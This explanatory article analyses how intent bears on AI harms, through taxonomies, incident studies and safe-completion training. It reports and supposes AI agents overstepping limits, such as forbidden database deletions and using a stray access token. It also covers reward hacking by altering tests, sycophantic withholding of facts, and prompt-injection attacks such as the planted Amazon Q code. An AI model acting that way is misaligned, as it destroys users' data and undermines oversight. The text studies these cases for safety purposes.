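# Intentional and unintentional harm in human-AI interaction, and whether a model can have intent

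## The meaning of intent, misuse and accident

Researchers, companies and courts sort harms involving AI systems partly by intent. They consider whether someone wanted the harm, whether it came about by error, or whether the system itself pursued it. Misuse is when a person turns the system to a harmful end, such as a fraudster having a chatbot write convincing letters. An accident is harm that nobody wanted, such as a coding tool wiping a company's files by mistake. These terms fit a simple tool like a hammer better than one that takes requests in plain English, picks its own steps and writes out reasons for them.

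Most systems of this sort run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it. An agent is a model that has been given a goal and tools, such as a browser or a computer's command line, and chooses its own steps. Agents vary in how autonomous they are. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided 695 documented incidents by whether the user took part at every step or the system worked alone between check-ins, and put 242 in the more autonomous group.

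### One deletion, five stories

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its servers and the agent erases the customer database. The log shows a single delete command, which could have several quite different explanations.

Perhaps an outsider hid a line of text in a supplier's invoice, ordering any AI system that read it to erase the database. When an employee asked the agent to summarise the invoice, the agent carried out the hidden order. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes such attacks as particularly hard to defend against because the instructions arrive in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls. Amazon had a related near miss in July 2025, when an intruder slipped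 code into its coding assistant, Amazon Q. The planted text told the assistant to delete files and cloud resources and presented this as cleaning, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the code went out to customers but a syntax error kept it from running.

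Or an employee with a grudge told the agent to erase the database, and it did. Adversarial harm is harm that a person seeks, either by misusing an AI system, as this employee does, or by attacking it, as the outsider does. *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, a Justice Department press release of May 2026, describes a similar case that didn't involve an AI agent. Two brothers lost their jobs at a US government contractor in an online meeting and, over the next several hours, deleted about 96 databases of government information. An earlier Justice Department release alleged that, about a minute after one deletion, one of them asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

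In a more innocent version, an employee asked for a "clean-up" of old files, and the agent mistook the customer database for one of them. This is accidental harm, which comes from an error or misunderstanding. The people involved did not aim at it, and neither did the system, on any account of model intent. Wang and colleagues list a similar case, in which a user asked Claude Cowork, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, to clean up a desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until it had removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs.

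Now suppose the employee asked the agent to install an update, but the disk was full. The agent wrote that company rules forbade erasing the database, then erased it anyway, which freed enough space for the update to finish. This is uninstructed harm, caused by a goal-directed action that nobody ordered. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. The freeze shows what the founder wanted, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the rule influenced the agent's choice of command.

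Finally, suppose an employee wrongly believes that a colleague has already copied the records to a new system, and tells the agent to erase the old one. The agent has just listed the contents of the new system, which is empty, but it erases the old one without telling the employee this. This harm is cooperative, meaning that it arises while a well-meaning user works with a model that does broadly what the user wants. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, can lead to cooperative harm. Cooperative, accidental and uninstructed harm together make up non-adversarial harm.

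"Cooperative" has no settled definition in this field. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) uses it to describe a way of working in which person and model make separate contributions to a shared goal. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) treats cooperativeness as a disposition of the model that invites exploitation when it is too strong and leads to poor social outcomes when it is too weak. Neither is a category of harm, unlike the headings that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects from earlier classifications, which are misuse, misalignment, mistakes, accidents and structural or systemic risks.

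Real events are untidier than the stories. In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, along with its backups. As Raj, in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports from the founder's account, the agent was working on a routine task when it met a mismatch in login credentials. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and used an access token that it had found in an unrelated file. Nobody had asked for a deletion, so the choice to delete was uninstructed. But the agent's own later explanation was that it had guessed the command would touch only the test copy, which makes the loss of the live data look like an accident. (The hosting company, Railway, told Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that it had restored the data.)

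### Whose intent

At least five parties can matter: the developer that trained the model, the company that deploys it, the user who sets the task, third parties such as the outsider or the customers, and the model itself, if it makes sense to speak of a model's intent.

In the hidden instruction example, whether the deletion was intentional depends on whose intent is meant. The outsider intended to destroy the database. For the employee, who wanted a summary, the loss was an accident. It was also an accident for the company, though perhaps one it had invited by letting an invoice-reading agent delete things. The developer didn't want the deletion either, but may have known that its model sometimes treats text in a document as an order.

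Definitions differ partly because they focus on different parties. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines misuse as a user's intentional use of a system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". That suits a developer planning its own defences, but it doesn't cover a developer who means harm. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems called the Columbia Convening, counts ill intent by either the builder or the user. It gives as an example PoisonGPT, a model that its makers built to spread misinformation. The proceedings also concede that a user's intent may shift over time and is often hard to discern. It is hard to discern in the database example because the spiteful employee and the mistaken one could type exactly the same sentence.

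### Four levels of fault

Lawyers have long worked on degrees of intent, and the most convenient vocabulary comes from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), a template for state legislatures that has no legal force of its own. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on culpability. Older words such as "maliciously" had no fixed meaning, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* notes, and the Code replaces them with four terms.

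A person acts *purposely* towards a result when it is that person's "conscious object" to cause it. The spiteful employee and the outsider both act purposely. The *Model Penal Code* uses "intentionally" to mean the same thing, which is narrower than everyday usage. A person acts *knowingly* when aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. An employee who orders a disk wiped to cut the storage bill, aware that it holds the only copy of the customer records, destroys those records knowingly. LawShelf, a legal education site, illustrates the difference with a woman who bombs an airliner to kill two of the hundred people aboard. She kills those two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly.

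*Recklessness* is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An employee is reckless if they suspect that the old folder still holds live records and say "go ahead" without looking. *Negligence* is the failure to perceive such a risk when one should have. An employee is negligent if they never consider that a clean-up might reach the database, although anyone in that job ought to. Recklessness also requires a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation, and negligence requires a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. Someone who took proper care and was unlucky falls below all four levels.

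The levels are ranked, so proof of purpose also satisfies any requirement of knowledge, recklessness or negligence. An honest mistake can rule out the higher levels without ruling out the lower ones. The employee who wrongly believed a copy existed did not lose the records purposely or knowingly. Whether that employee was reckless or negligent depends on any doubts the employee had and on how easy it would have been to check.

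Applying these levels to the agent is an analogy, since "person" in the *Model Penal Code* covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations. The analogy is weakest for the higher levels, because a "conscious object", awareness and conscious disregard are all states of mind, and whether a model has any is in dispute. Negligence is the easiest to apply, because it compares conduct with a standard and requires no particular thought. People still apply the higher levels to agents, because agents produce text that sounds like testimony. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". Its conduct resembles recklessness if something in its processing had registered the danger to the live data, and negligence if nothing had. The word "guessed" is compatible with either, and the agent wrote it after the event, in answer to the founder's question.

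Shah and colleagues avoid the problem of awareness by defining "know" very broadly. They call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and they say it "knows" anything one could in principle predict from the system itself or from its training, even if it could never put the factor into words. If the system jokes about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral, they call the harm a mistake, because the reason for it lies outside the system. The misread clean-up is likewise a mistake if nothing available to the agent marked the database as live, but it is misalignment if training had rewarded finishing over checking. The silence in the cooperative story is also misalignment if training had rewarded agreement, though few people would call either case of misalignment intended.

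### Means, side effects and the model's own words

The bomber's ninety-eight other victims illustrate the difference between a means and a side effect, which the four levels only partly capture. A means is a result that someone brings about in order to reach a goal, while a side effect comes with the action but serves no goal. When the agent erased the database to make room for the update, the deletion was a means. If it had instead reformatted the disk for some technical reason, and the records happened to be there, their loss would have been a side effect, even if the agent had fully foreseen it. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the plan would still succeed if the records somehow survived. It would fail if the agent needed their space for the update, but succeed if the agent only needed to reformat the disk. Formal definitions of intention build on tests of this kind.

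One could also ask a person what they intended. The closest equivalent for a model is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. The note that erasing was forbidden would be part of it. This text is evidence of intent, and often the best available, but it may not reflect what drives the behaviour. A model could write down the rule and then act from a habit that the rule didn't affect.

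Training can create such habits through reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not want. If a developer gave an agent points for every storage warning it cleared, the agent could score highly by erasing databases. An agent with that habit might delete the customer records without representing the customers at all. Shah and colleagues describe the closely related "specification gaming" as very common.

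Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition (stated or internal) that it may be in a test, further complicates judgements about intent. An agent that believed the database was a researcher's mock-up acted with a different intent from one that believed it was real. Good behaviour is also weaker evidence of good intent when the model suspects it is being tested.

### Cause, blame and prevention

Arguments about such incidents often run three questions together: what caused the harm, who is to blame, and what would prevent a repeat.

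Intent matters least to the question of cause. In every version of the story, a delete command ran with valid credentials on records that had no other copy. Someone's intent may explain why the command ran, but it is one cause among several, and an investigator can establish most of the others without it. Wang and colleagues deliberately based their twelve types of failure on observable evidence in the source reports and left out inferred intentions. Two coders who separately classified a fifth of the incidents agreed well. The drawback is that very different incidents end up in the same category. "Boundary violation" includes an agent that was asked to find cheap eggs and bought a dozen, and another that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

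Intent matters most for assigning blame, which depends on who is being judged and whether they acted purposely, negligently or somewhere in between. The spiteful employee acted purposely. In the clean-up story, the most serious fault may be the company's negligence in giving the agent such broad access. Courts have their own rules for deciding who pays or is punished.

For prevention, intent matters mainly because it helps determine which kind of defence to use. Shah and colleagues therefore group risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. Ordinary safety engineering can prevent much of the harm from misunderstandings, because no one is looking for gaps that the tests missed, as an attacker would. Shah and colleagues propose restricted access and monitoring against a hostile user, and better training against a misaligned model, backed by controls that treat the model as an untrusted insider.

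Other measures help regardless of what anyone intended. A backup the agent could not access would have saved the customer records in all five stories. PocketOS's founder complained that the deletion command had no confirmation step, and Wang and colleagues found that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up an agent as well as on the model. But simply asking for confirmation would do little to help the employee who believed the records had been copied to the new system, because that employee would confirm. In that case, the agent has to report that the new system is empty.

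## Two classifications of AI harm by intent

Two research projects have sorted AI harms by intent on a large scale. The AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain, collects risks that other writers have described. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, worked from reports of actual incidents. Both divide harms into intentional and unintentional, but the MIT scheme allows an AI system to have the intent, while CSET's recognises only human intent. If an AI agent erases a customer database to make room for an update, the loss could count as intentional under the MIT scheme and unintentional under CSET's.

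### Entity, intent and timing

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and frameworks. They coded 1,480 of these risks on three questions, giving each risk one answer per question.

*Entity* is the party whose decision or action causes the risk, either a human or an AI system. "Other" covers risks that arise from the interaction of the two and risks whose cause the original author left unclear. *Timing* separates risks that arise before a system's deployment from those that arise afterwards, with "other" for risks that span both or have no stated time. Under *intent*, a risk is intentional if it comes from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", unintentional if the outcome is unexpected, and "other" if the author did not make this clear.

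The MIT definition of intentional harm does not require wanting the harm, so it is broader than purpose in the *Model Penal Code*. The deaths of the ninety-eight passengers the airline bomber did not want to kill are intentional under this definition because they were an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The definition therefore does not distinguish purpose from knowledge, or means from foreseen side effects. "Unintentional" is just as broad, covering recklessness, negligence and bad luck.

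Slattery and colleagues attributed 42% of the coded risks to AI systems, 38% to humans and 21% to "other" (figures are rounded). They classed 35% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as "other". They coded 62% as arising after deployment and 13% before it. These are shares of the risks that framework writers chose to include, so they don't measure how often each kind of harm happens. The repository also doesn't record likelihood or severity.

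### Where "AI, intentional" came from

Slattery and colleagues started with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's scheme, citing its 2016 version, because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. They tried it on a sample of risks and changed it where risks did not fit, repeating this over three rounds.

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies the ways an AI system can become dangerous by stage (before or after deployment) and by four causes. Three of the causes are external to the system: deliberate acts, mistakes, and the environment (for instance, a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory). The fourth, "independently", covers changes the system makes to itself.

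In this grid, only people act "on purpose". Examples include a saboteur on the development team and a hacker who reverses a sign in a medical system's objective so that it tries to maximise cancer cases. Yampolskiy put an AI system that kills people to protect itself under "by mistake", alongside undetected bugs and misinterpreted commands. The "independently" category includes a system that pretends to be harmless for years while it waits to take over, even though this behaviour is highly purposeful.

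Slattery and colleagues turned these causes into two separate questions, who caused the risk and whether the outcome was expected. Because any answer to one can be paired with any answer to the other, their classification includes a combination that Yampolskiy's grid lacks, an AI system that causes harm intentionally.

### What the cell contains

About 8% of the coded risks fall in this cell, made up of 5% that occur after deployment and 3% with no single stage. In an earlier edition of the repository, which covered 1,612 risks, frameworks described human-caused risks more often as intentional (roughly 23% of the total) than unintentional (11%). They described AI-caused risks more often as unintentional (21%) than intentional (8%).

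Slattery and colleagues assigned the same intent to every risk from some source documents. For example, they coded every risk they took from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, as intentional and caused by AI. That paper is about dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to deceive people, carry out cyberattacks and copy itself to other computers. But being able to write malicious software doesn't mean a model intends harm, and when it does write some, the user may be the only one with a harmful goal. Another of the repository's topics fits that category better, AI systems that pursue their own goals against human ones, for example by deceiving their developers to gain power.

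It is also unclear whose goal the definition refers to. Slattery and colleagues define intent in terms of "an entity pursuing a goal", presumably the entity that caused the risk. But one of their examples of an intentional risk is an AI system that someone has deliberately programmed to deceive or to show bias, where the goal is the programmer's. If someone classifying this risk answers "AI" to the question of who acted and "intentional" because of what the programmer wanted, they put it in the same cell as a system with a goal of its own.

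If the goal must be the system's own, whether a model can meet the definition depends on how "goal" and "expected" are interpreted. On an undemanding reading, a satellite navigation unit has the goal of finding a short route and expects to arrive at a particular time. The agent that predicted a deletion would free enough disk space, and then carried it out, also meets the definition, as would almost any program that plans ahead, including many whose harms nobody would call intentional. On a more demanding reading, a goal is something the system wants and an expectation is something it believes, so nobody can assign cases to the cell without first settling whether models want or believe anything.

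Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its author presented it and tried not to infer intent themselves, so they did not have to choose. This was sensible for a review of other people's frameworks. The 8% therefore measures how often experts write about AI systems as if they had aims, and someone who doubts that models can intend anything could accept every number in the repository.

### Six mechanisms drawn from incidents

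In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) instead worked from incidents in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reported harms and near misses that had more than 1,200 entries by 2025. CSET researchers had already annotated over 200 of these with what they call the chain of harm, the series of events that leads from a system's deployment to the damage. Hoffmann found six recurring patterns in these chains. Because the annotated incidents were not a random sample and the database had since grown by more than half, Hoffmann then tested the six patterns on a random sample of 200.

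Three of the mechanisms are intentional. In *harm by design*, a developer builds a system for a harmful task and it does the task. Dozens of incidents in the database involve apps for making fake intimate images of real people, mostly women and girls. Hoffmann also includes search rankings that the shopping platforms Coupang and Amazon India allegedly rigged in favour of their own products, and military targeting systems, whose makers and users both intend harm, even though the systems may be lawful.

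In *misuse*, only the user intends harm. Users of the forum 4chan used ElevenLabs' voice generator to make celebrities appear to say hateful things. Antisemitic groups misused a much simpler system, Google's image search, by labelling pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller". No such product exists, so the search engine had no other images for the phrase and ranked the ovens first.

*Attacks on AI systems* exploit security weaknesses to make a system misbehave. Most of those in the database took place in experiments, including one in which researchers found they could make a Tesla on autopilot veer towards oncoming traffic. The attacks that did harm were often jailbreaks, in which users word their requests to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get help with a scam is both attacking the system and misusing it.

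*AI failures* are unintentional errors, malfunctions, declines in performance and biased outputs. Arkansas, for example, introduced an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive. It handled diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly, and more than 19% of the people on the programme got incorrect results. Neither the state agency nor the vendor noticed the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

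*Failures of human oversight* happen when a person responsible for catching a machine's errors lets them through. A testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a British visa. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have alerted anyone that something was wrong with it. Human reviewers still ruled more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas based on their list.

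*Integration harm* comes from a system that works as intended in a setting it does not suit. Starbucks, for example, adopted scheduling software that matched shifts to the expected number of customers. The software saved the company money, but workers' shifts changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely.

In all of these, the intent belongs to developers, deployers, users or attackers. Hoffmann describes AI failures as "generally unexpected by the developer, deployer, and user", regardless of what the system itself may have expected. If an agent deletes a database without being told to, that is therefore most naturally an AI failure, like the Arkansas miscalculations, even if the agent had written out its plan beforehand.

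AI failures were the most common mechanism in the random sample, with 89 of the 200 incidents, and unintentional mechanisms accounted for most incidents overall. In 48 incidents Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders seldom know whether someone built a model to cause harm or abused an existing one. Both are intentional, so this uncertainty doesn't change the split between intentional and unintentional harm. Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, and that many incidents come from negligence or from reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm. Hoffmann counts these as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary, which does affect the split.

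The two definitions can classify the Starbucks incident differently. Hoffmann judges intent by purpose and considers the harm unintentional because the company is unlikely to have deployed the software to make its staff's lives harder. Under the MIT definition, the harm was intentional if managers expected the erratic shifts and went ahead anyway to cut costs.

Restricting intent to people has a longer history. In 2019 Microsoft and Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a list for engineers and policymakers. It separates intentional failures, which require an adversary, such as someone who slips bad examples into the training data, from unintended ones, which include reward hacking. At the time, the standard examples of reward hacking were game-playing programs that found loopholes in their scoring, and few people would have suggested that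 those programs had intent. A present-day coding agent may write that it will alter a test so that its faulty program passes, and then do so. Under the 2019 list this is still reward hacking and therefore unintended, although under the MIT definition it could be an expected outcome of pursuing a goal.

### What went wrong in 499 incidents

The CSET sample covers every sort of AI, from parole software to driver assistance. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers only systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Its 499 incidents come from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. Two of the researchers practised together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

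For each incident, they recorded the type of output, who suffered, what the harm was, and every failure that contributed. The failures fall into 14 "failure modes", which arise in a system's design, development and evaluation, release, or use. An incident can have several failure modes, so the shares below overlap.

| Failure mode | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 40% |
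| Problematic data collection and use | 86 | 17% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | 16% |
| Hallucination (false claims presented as fact) | 56 | 11% |
| Failure to comply with contextual norms | 36 | 7% |
| Poor quality training data | 25 | 5% |
| Improper use | 23 | 5% |
| Lack of robustness against adversarial prompting | 19 | 4% |
| Failure of safety guardrails | 13 | 3% |
| Five others | 2 to 7 each | about 1% or less each |

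Failures in how people used the system contributed to 301 incidents, or 60%. Most of the incidents harmed someone who had not used the system, often the subject of a deepfake or the victim of a scam that relied on one.

Malicious harm is therefore the most common kind in this count, whereas error is the most common in Hoffmann's. Li and colleagues noticed a similar contrast with an earlier study of 639 incidents, which covered all kinds of AI and found mostly non-malicious harm. They attribute it to generative AI causing different harms. This is plausible, because a tool that can imitate anyone's face or voice is more useful to a fraudster than a parole algorithm is. But news coverage probably exaggerates the difference, because journalists report deepfakes of politicians, while employees who pass off a chatbot's work as their own have good reason to hide it.

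Only "malicious use" refers to a wish to harm others. "Undisclosed or unwelcome use" can be just as deliberate. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay means to deceive the teacher, but usually doesn't mean to hurt anyone. "Improper use" is closer to negligence. It applies when a user fails to properly review the output for a task that requires a professional licence or has to meet industry standards.

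### One lawyer's false citations

*People v. Crabill* (2023), a Colorado disciplinary case, concerned a lawyer who filed a motion with case citations from ChatGPT that he had not checked. Some of the cases did not exist. The lawyer discovered the problem before the hearing but did not withdraw the motion or warn the court. When the judge questioned the citations, the lawyer blamed an intern, and he did not admit using ChatGPT until six days later. The disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day, with ninety days to be served and the rest stayed on condition of probation.

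The case had three stages, and the lawyer's state of mind was different at each. The table applies the schemes to every stage.

| Scheme | ChatGPT invents cases | The lawyer files them unchecked | The lawyer finds out and hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | By mistake | By mistake, after deployment | No place |
| Slattery and colleagues | AI, unintentional | Human or "other", unintentional | Human, intentional |
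| Hoffmann | AI failure | Failure of human oversight | No separate mechanism |
| Microsoft and Berkman Klein | Unintended, no close match | Not covered | Not covered |
| Li and colleagues | Hallucination | Improper use | No separate failure mode |

The schemes classify the invented cases as unintended. They differ first in how many causes an incident can have. Li and colleagues coded false citations in court as both hallucination and improper use, since the harm required both a model that made up the cases and a user who failed to verify them. Hoffmann also allows several mechanisms at once, but the MIT scheme requires a coder to pick one entity. The choice between "AI" and "human" then depends on whether the coder thinks the main problem is ChatGPT making things up or lawyers not reading what they file. The best answer is probably "other", because it took both ChatGPT and the lawyers to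 mislead the court.

They also disagree about the concealment. The MIT scheme clearly counts it as intentional, since the lawyer had a goal, presumably to avoid embarrassment, and could expect that silence would leave the court with false authorities. Hoffmann's mechanisms don't cover it, because they require a direct link between the harm and an AI system's behaviour, and ChatGPT was no longer involved. The concealment mattered a good deal to the disciplinary judge, because the violations included dishonesty as well as incompetence.

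None of the schemes separates cases at the second stage by how much the lawyer knew about ChatGPT. Li and colleagues mention a Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce and said she had not realised that ChatGPT could produce them. If that was true, she was at most negligent. A lawyer who had read about the problem and filed anyway would have been reckless. Both would count as "unintentional" in MIT's scheme, failures of oversight in CSET's and "improper use" in Li and colleagues'.

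### Intent coded by machine

The AI Incident Database has applied the MIT scheme to its own entries, using an automated process that Simon Mylius developed. By mid-2026 the process had classified 988 incidents: 560 as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as "other". It recorded the entity as AI in 699 incidents, human in 281 and "other" in 8.

At least 127 incidents, or 13% of the total, must combine "AI" with "intentional", because the 281 human-caused incidents and the 8 "other" ones could account for at most 289 of the 416 intentional incidents. This share is larger than the 8% in the repository, even though the repository's sources include a good deal of speculation about future systems with goals of their own. Many news reports describe biased algorithms and fake videos, but it is hard to believe that they describe 127 AI systems that expected to do harm.

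More likely, the label confuses the AI's goals with those of the people behind it. The guidance for the automated coding includes the example of an AI system that someone has programmed to deceive. A classifier that follows this guidance could label a surveillance tool or a rigged search ranking "AI" because the software did the work, and "intentional" because the company wanted the result. The totals are consistent with this explanation. The number of incidents with a human cause (281) is almost the same as the number in the category of malicious actors and misuse (283), so the classifier may have reserved "human" for malicious actors and attributed nearly everything else to the AI. The match could be a coincidence, and only a check of individual incidents would settle it. The database publishes no accuracy figure with the totals.

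News reports also make intent hard to judge. The MIT scheme classifies intent by how a risk is "presented", and a journalist's presentation depends on who talked and what makes a good headline. The public learned of the PocketOS deletion through the founder's account, and one outlet ran it under a headline about an agent going "rogue". A classifier could reasonably read that as an AI system acting on purpose, but the agent's own explanation, that it had guessed wrongly, would lead it to label the same event "unintentional". Human coders face the same difficulty, but they can at least notice when a report lacks detail and say so.

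This is why the repository's large "other" categories are somewhat reassuring, even though they look like a weakness. Slattery and colleagues left intent open for 30% of the risks, while the automated process did so for about 1% of incidents. Some of that gap is justified, since a report of an actual event usually has more detail than a heading like "privacy risks". But when Hoffmann closely studied incidents from the same database, many fell between accidental and intentional, and Hoffmann had to adopt a default rule for them. The automated process therefore probably assigned intent to some incidents without enough evidence.

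The repository's coding also has limits. One person coded each risk, with discussion where needed, and Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether independent users would code the risks the same way. The entity category "other" combines risks caused by a human and an AI system together with risks whose cause is unclear. It contains 21% of the coded risks, and the published percentage does not separate the two kinds.

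### No clear place for cooperative harm

That matters most for cooperative harm, which a user and a model produce together. The 2026 paper's definition of "other" allows for such harm. The repository's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines the category as "some other reason or ambiguous" and doesn't mention interaction. The guidance for the automated coding doesn't mention it either, which may be one reason why only 8 of the 988 incidents were coded as "other".

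Slattery and colleagues separately classify harms by type, and cooperative harms, which a user and a model produce together, appear in several parts of that classification. Excessive trust in a chatbot is listed under human-computer interaction. Sycophancy is listed under misinformation, as one reason models say false things. Somebody looking for cooperative harms would have to search both headings and then read the individual entries.

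The nearest category in CSET's scheme is failure of human oversight, but it covers only cases where a machine makes a recommendation and a person fails to correct it. In the customer records example, the employee wrongly believed that a copy existed, and the agent could have caught the error. Hoffmann lists no mechanism for this. One could call the agent's silence an AI failure, though the agent did exactly what the user asked, or an integration harm, though an agent was a suitable tool for managing files.

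Li and colleagues mention an incident in which a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. The reports did not establish whether this was the wrong decision, so the researchers assumed it was, following their rule of coding the worst case when harm was uncertain. This let them count the incident, but whether it was harmful depends on how ill the dog was and what the user had told the chatbot.

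Many cooperative harms never become incidents. Hoffmann relied on databases of discrete events, as did Li and colleagues, and both acknowledge that these databases miss damage that builds up slowly. Hoffmann's examples are students who learn less because they lean on AI and people whose relationships suffer because of AI companions. Nobody has to intend either harm, and there may be no specific date to report.

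## Judging the intent of the user

The researchers who classified AI incidents judged intent after the event, often from a news report or court record. A chatbot has to respond before anything has happened, usually with only the request to go on. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its approach to this problem with GPT-5.

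OpenAI's earlier models learned to answer a request in full if it looked harmless and to refuse if it looked ill-meant. The refusals were short and uniform. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examines 144 bare refusals from the older GPT-4o, of which 72% were identical.

Judging the user's intent works well enough when someone asks outright for help with a crime, but it works badly for dual-use requests, where the same information can serve legitimate or harmful ends. Yuan and colleagues give two versions of a question about the battery and wiring needed to light a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed specifications when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it asked more bluntly how to light the material. Both versions asked for the same information, so a user with harmful intent could get it by phrasing the request as an engineering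 question.

Making a model stricter or more lenient doesn't solve this when it can only refuse or answer in full. A strict model turns away students and professionals, while a lenient one gives full answers to anyone who sounds like them.

### Scoring the answer

Safe-completion training shifts the judgement from the user's request to the model's answer. OpenAI's old policy on illicit behaviour depended on whether the user was seeking advice for wrongdoing, while the new one depends on whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier. The new policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions for stealing a car.

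In the first of two training stages, the model learns from examples to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests in full. For restricted topics, it gives a "safe completion", meaning general guidance without operational detail. When it can't safely help even in part, it refuses, gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

In the second stage, the model practises on safety-related requests while other models score its answers. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

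*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer with a severe violation has a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however useful it is. A safe but useless answer earns little. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal or a safer way to reach the user's goal.

Suppose someone asks how to open a lock without its key. The person may be a locked-out tenant, a hobbyist or a burglar. With invented scores, three possible answers might compare like this:

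| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Step-by-step instructions for a common front-door lock | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| How locks work in general, how to find a locksmith and what proof of residence to bring | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The last answer scores highest, and the model doesn't need to work out who is asking. But if the safety score for the instructions were 0.8, perhaps because hobbyists publish similar ones openly, the full answer would have the highest score instead, at 0.80. Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy. The formula is slightly less strict, since an answer that mildly violates the policy can still score highest if it is useful enough.

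Intent still matters in some cases. The scoring models receive the request as well as the answer, so the wording of the request can affect the scores. If the user says they want to get into a neighbour's flat while she is away, the policy requires the model to refuse to give even general information that it would give to anyone else. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, accordingly allows both refusals and safe completions in response to harmful instructions.

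### What the comparison found

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. In a controlled experiment, they compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. This second comparison is more realistic but less conclusive, because those models differ in many other ways.

In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, though it did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

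Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers and 87% of the refusal-trained answers safe. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30% of the time. The rest were ties.

In the controlled experiment, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. However, the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and a response that only offers safety education 2, so a model can gain a whole point by replacing bare refusals with safety education.

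An outside test found that answering dual-use requests in general terms was no safer than answering them directly. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. For the dual-use requests, an automated grader judged 58% of general answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers in which the model first turned the request into a safer task. In the lock example, a general account of which locks are weakest could help a burglar choose a house, while advice on proving to a locksmith that you live there would not.

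In about a quarter of the sets, rewording the dual-use request still changed whether the models' answers were safe. GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5, had the best overall combination of safety and helpfulness. Yet when Uppaal and colleagues showed it requests it had answered unsafely, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal as the right response, so it could identify the risk but had not acted on it. The exact percentages are uncertain because the grader's harm scores differed most from human ratings on dual-use answers.

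### Writing the intent down

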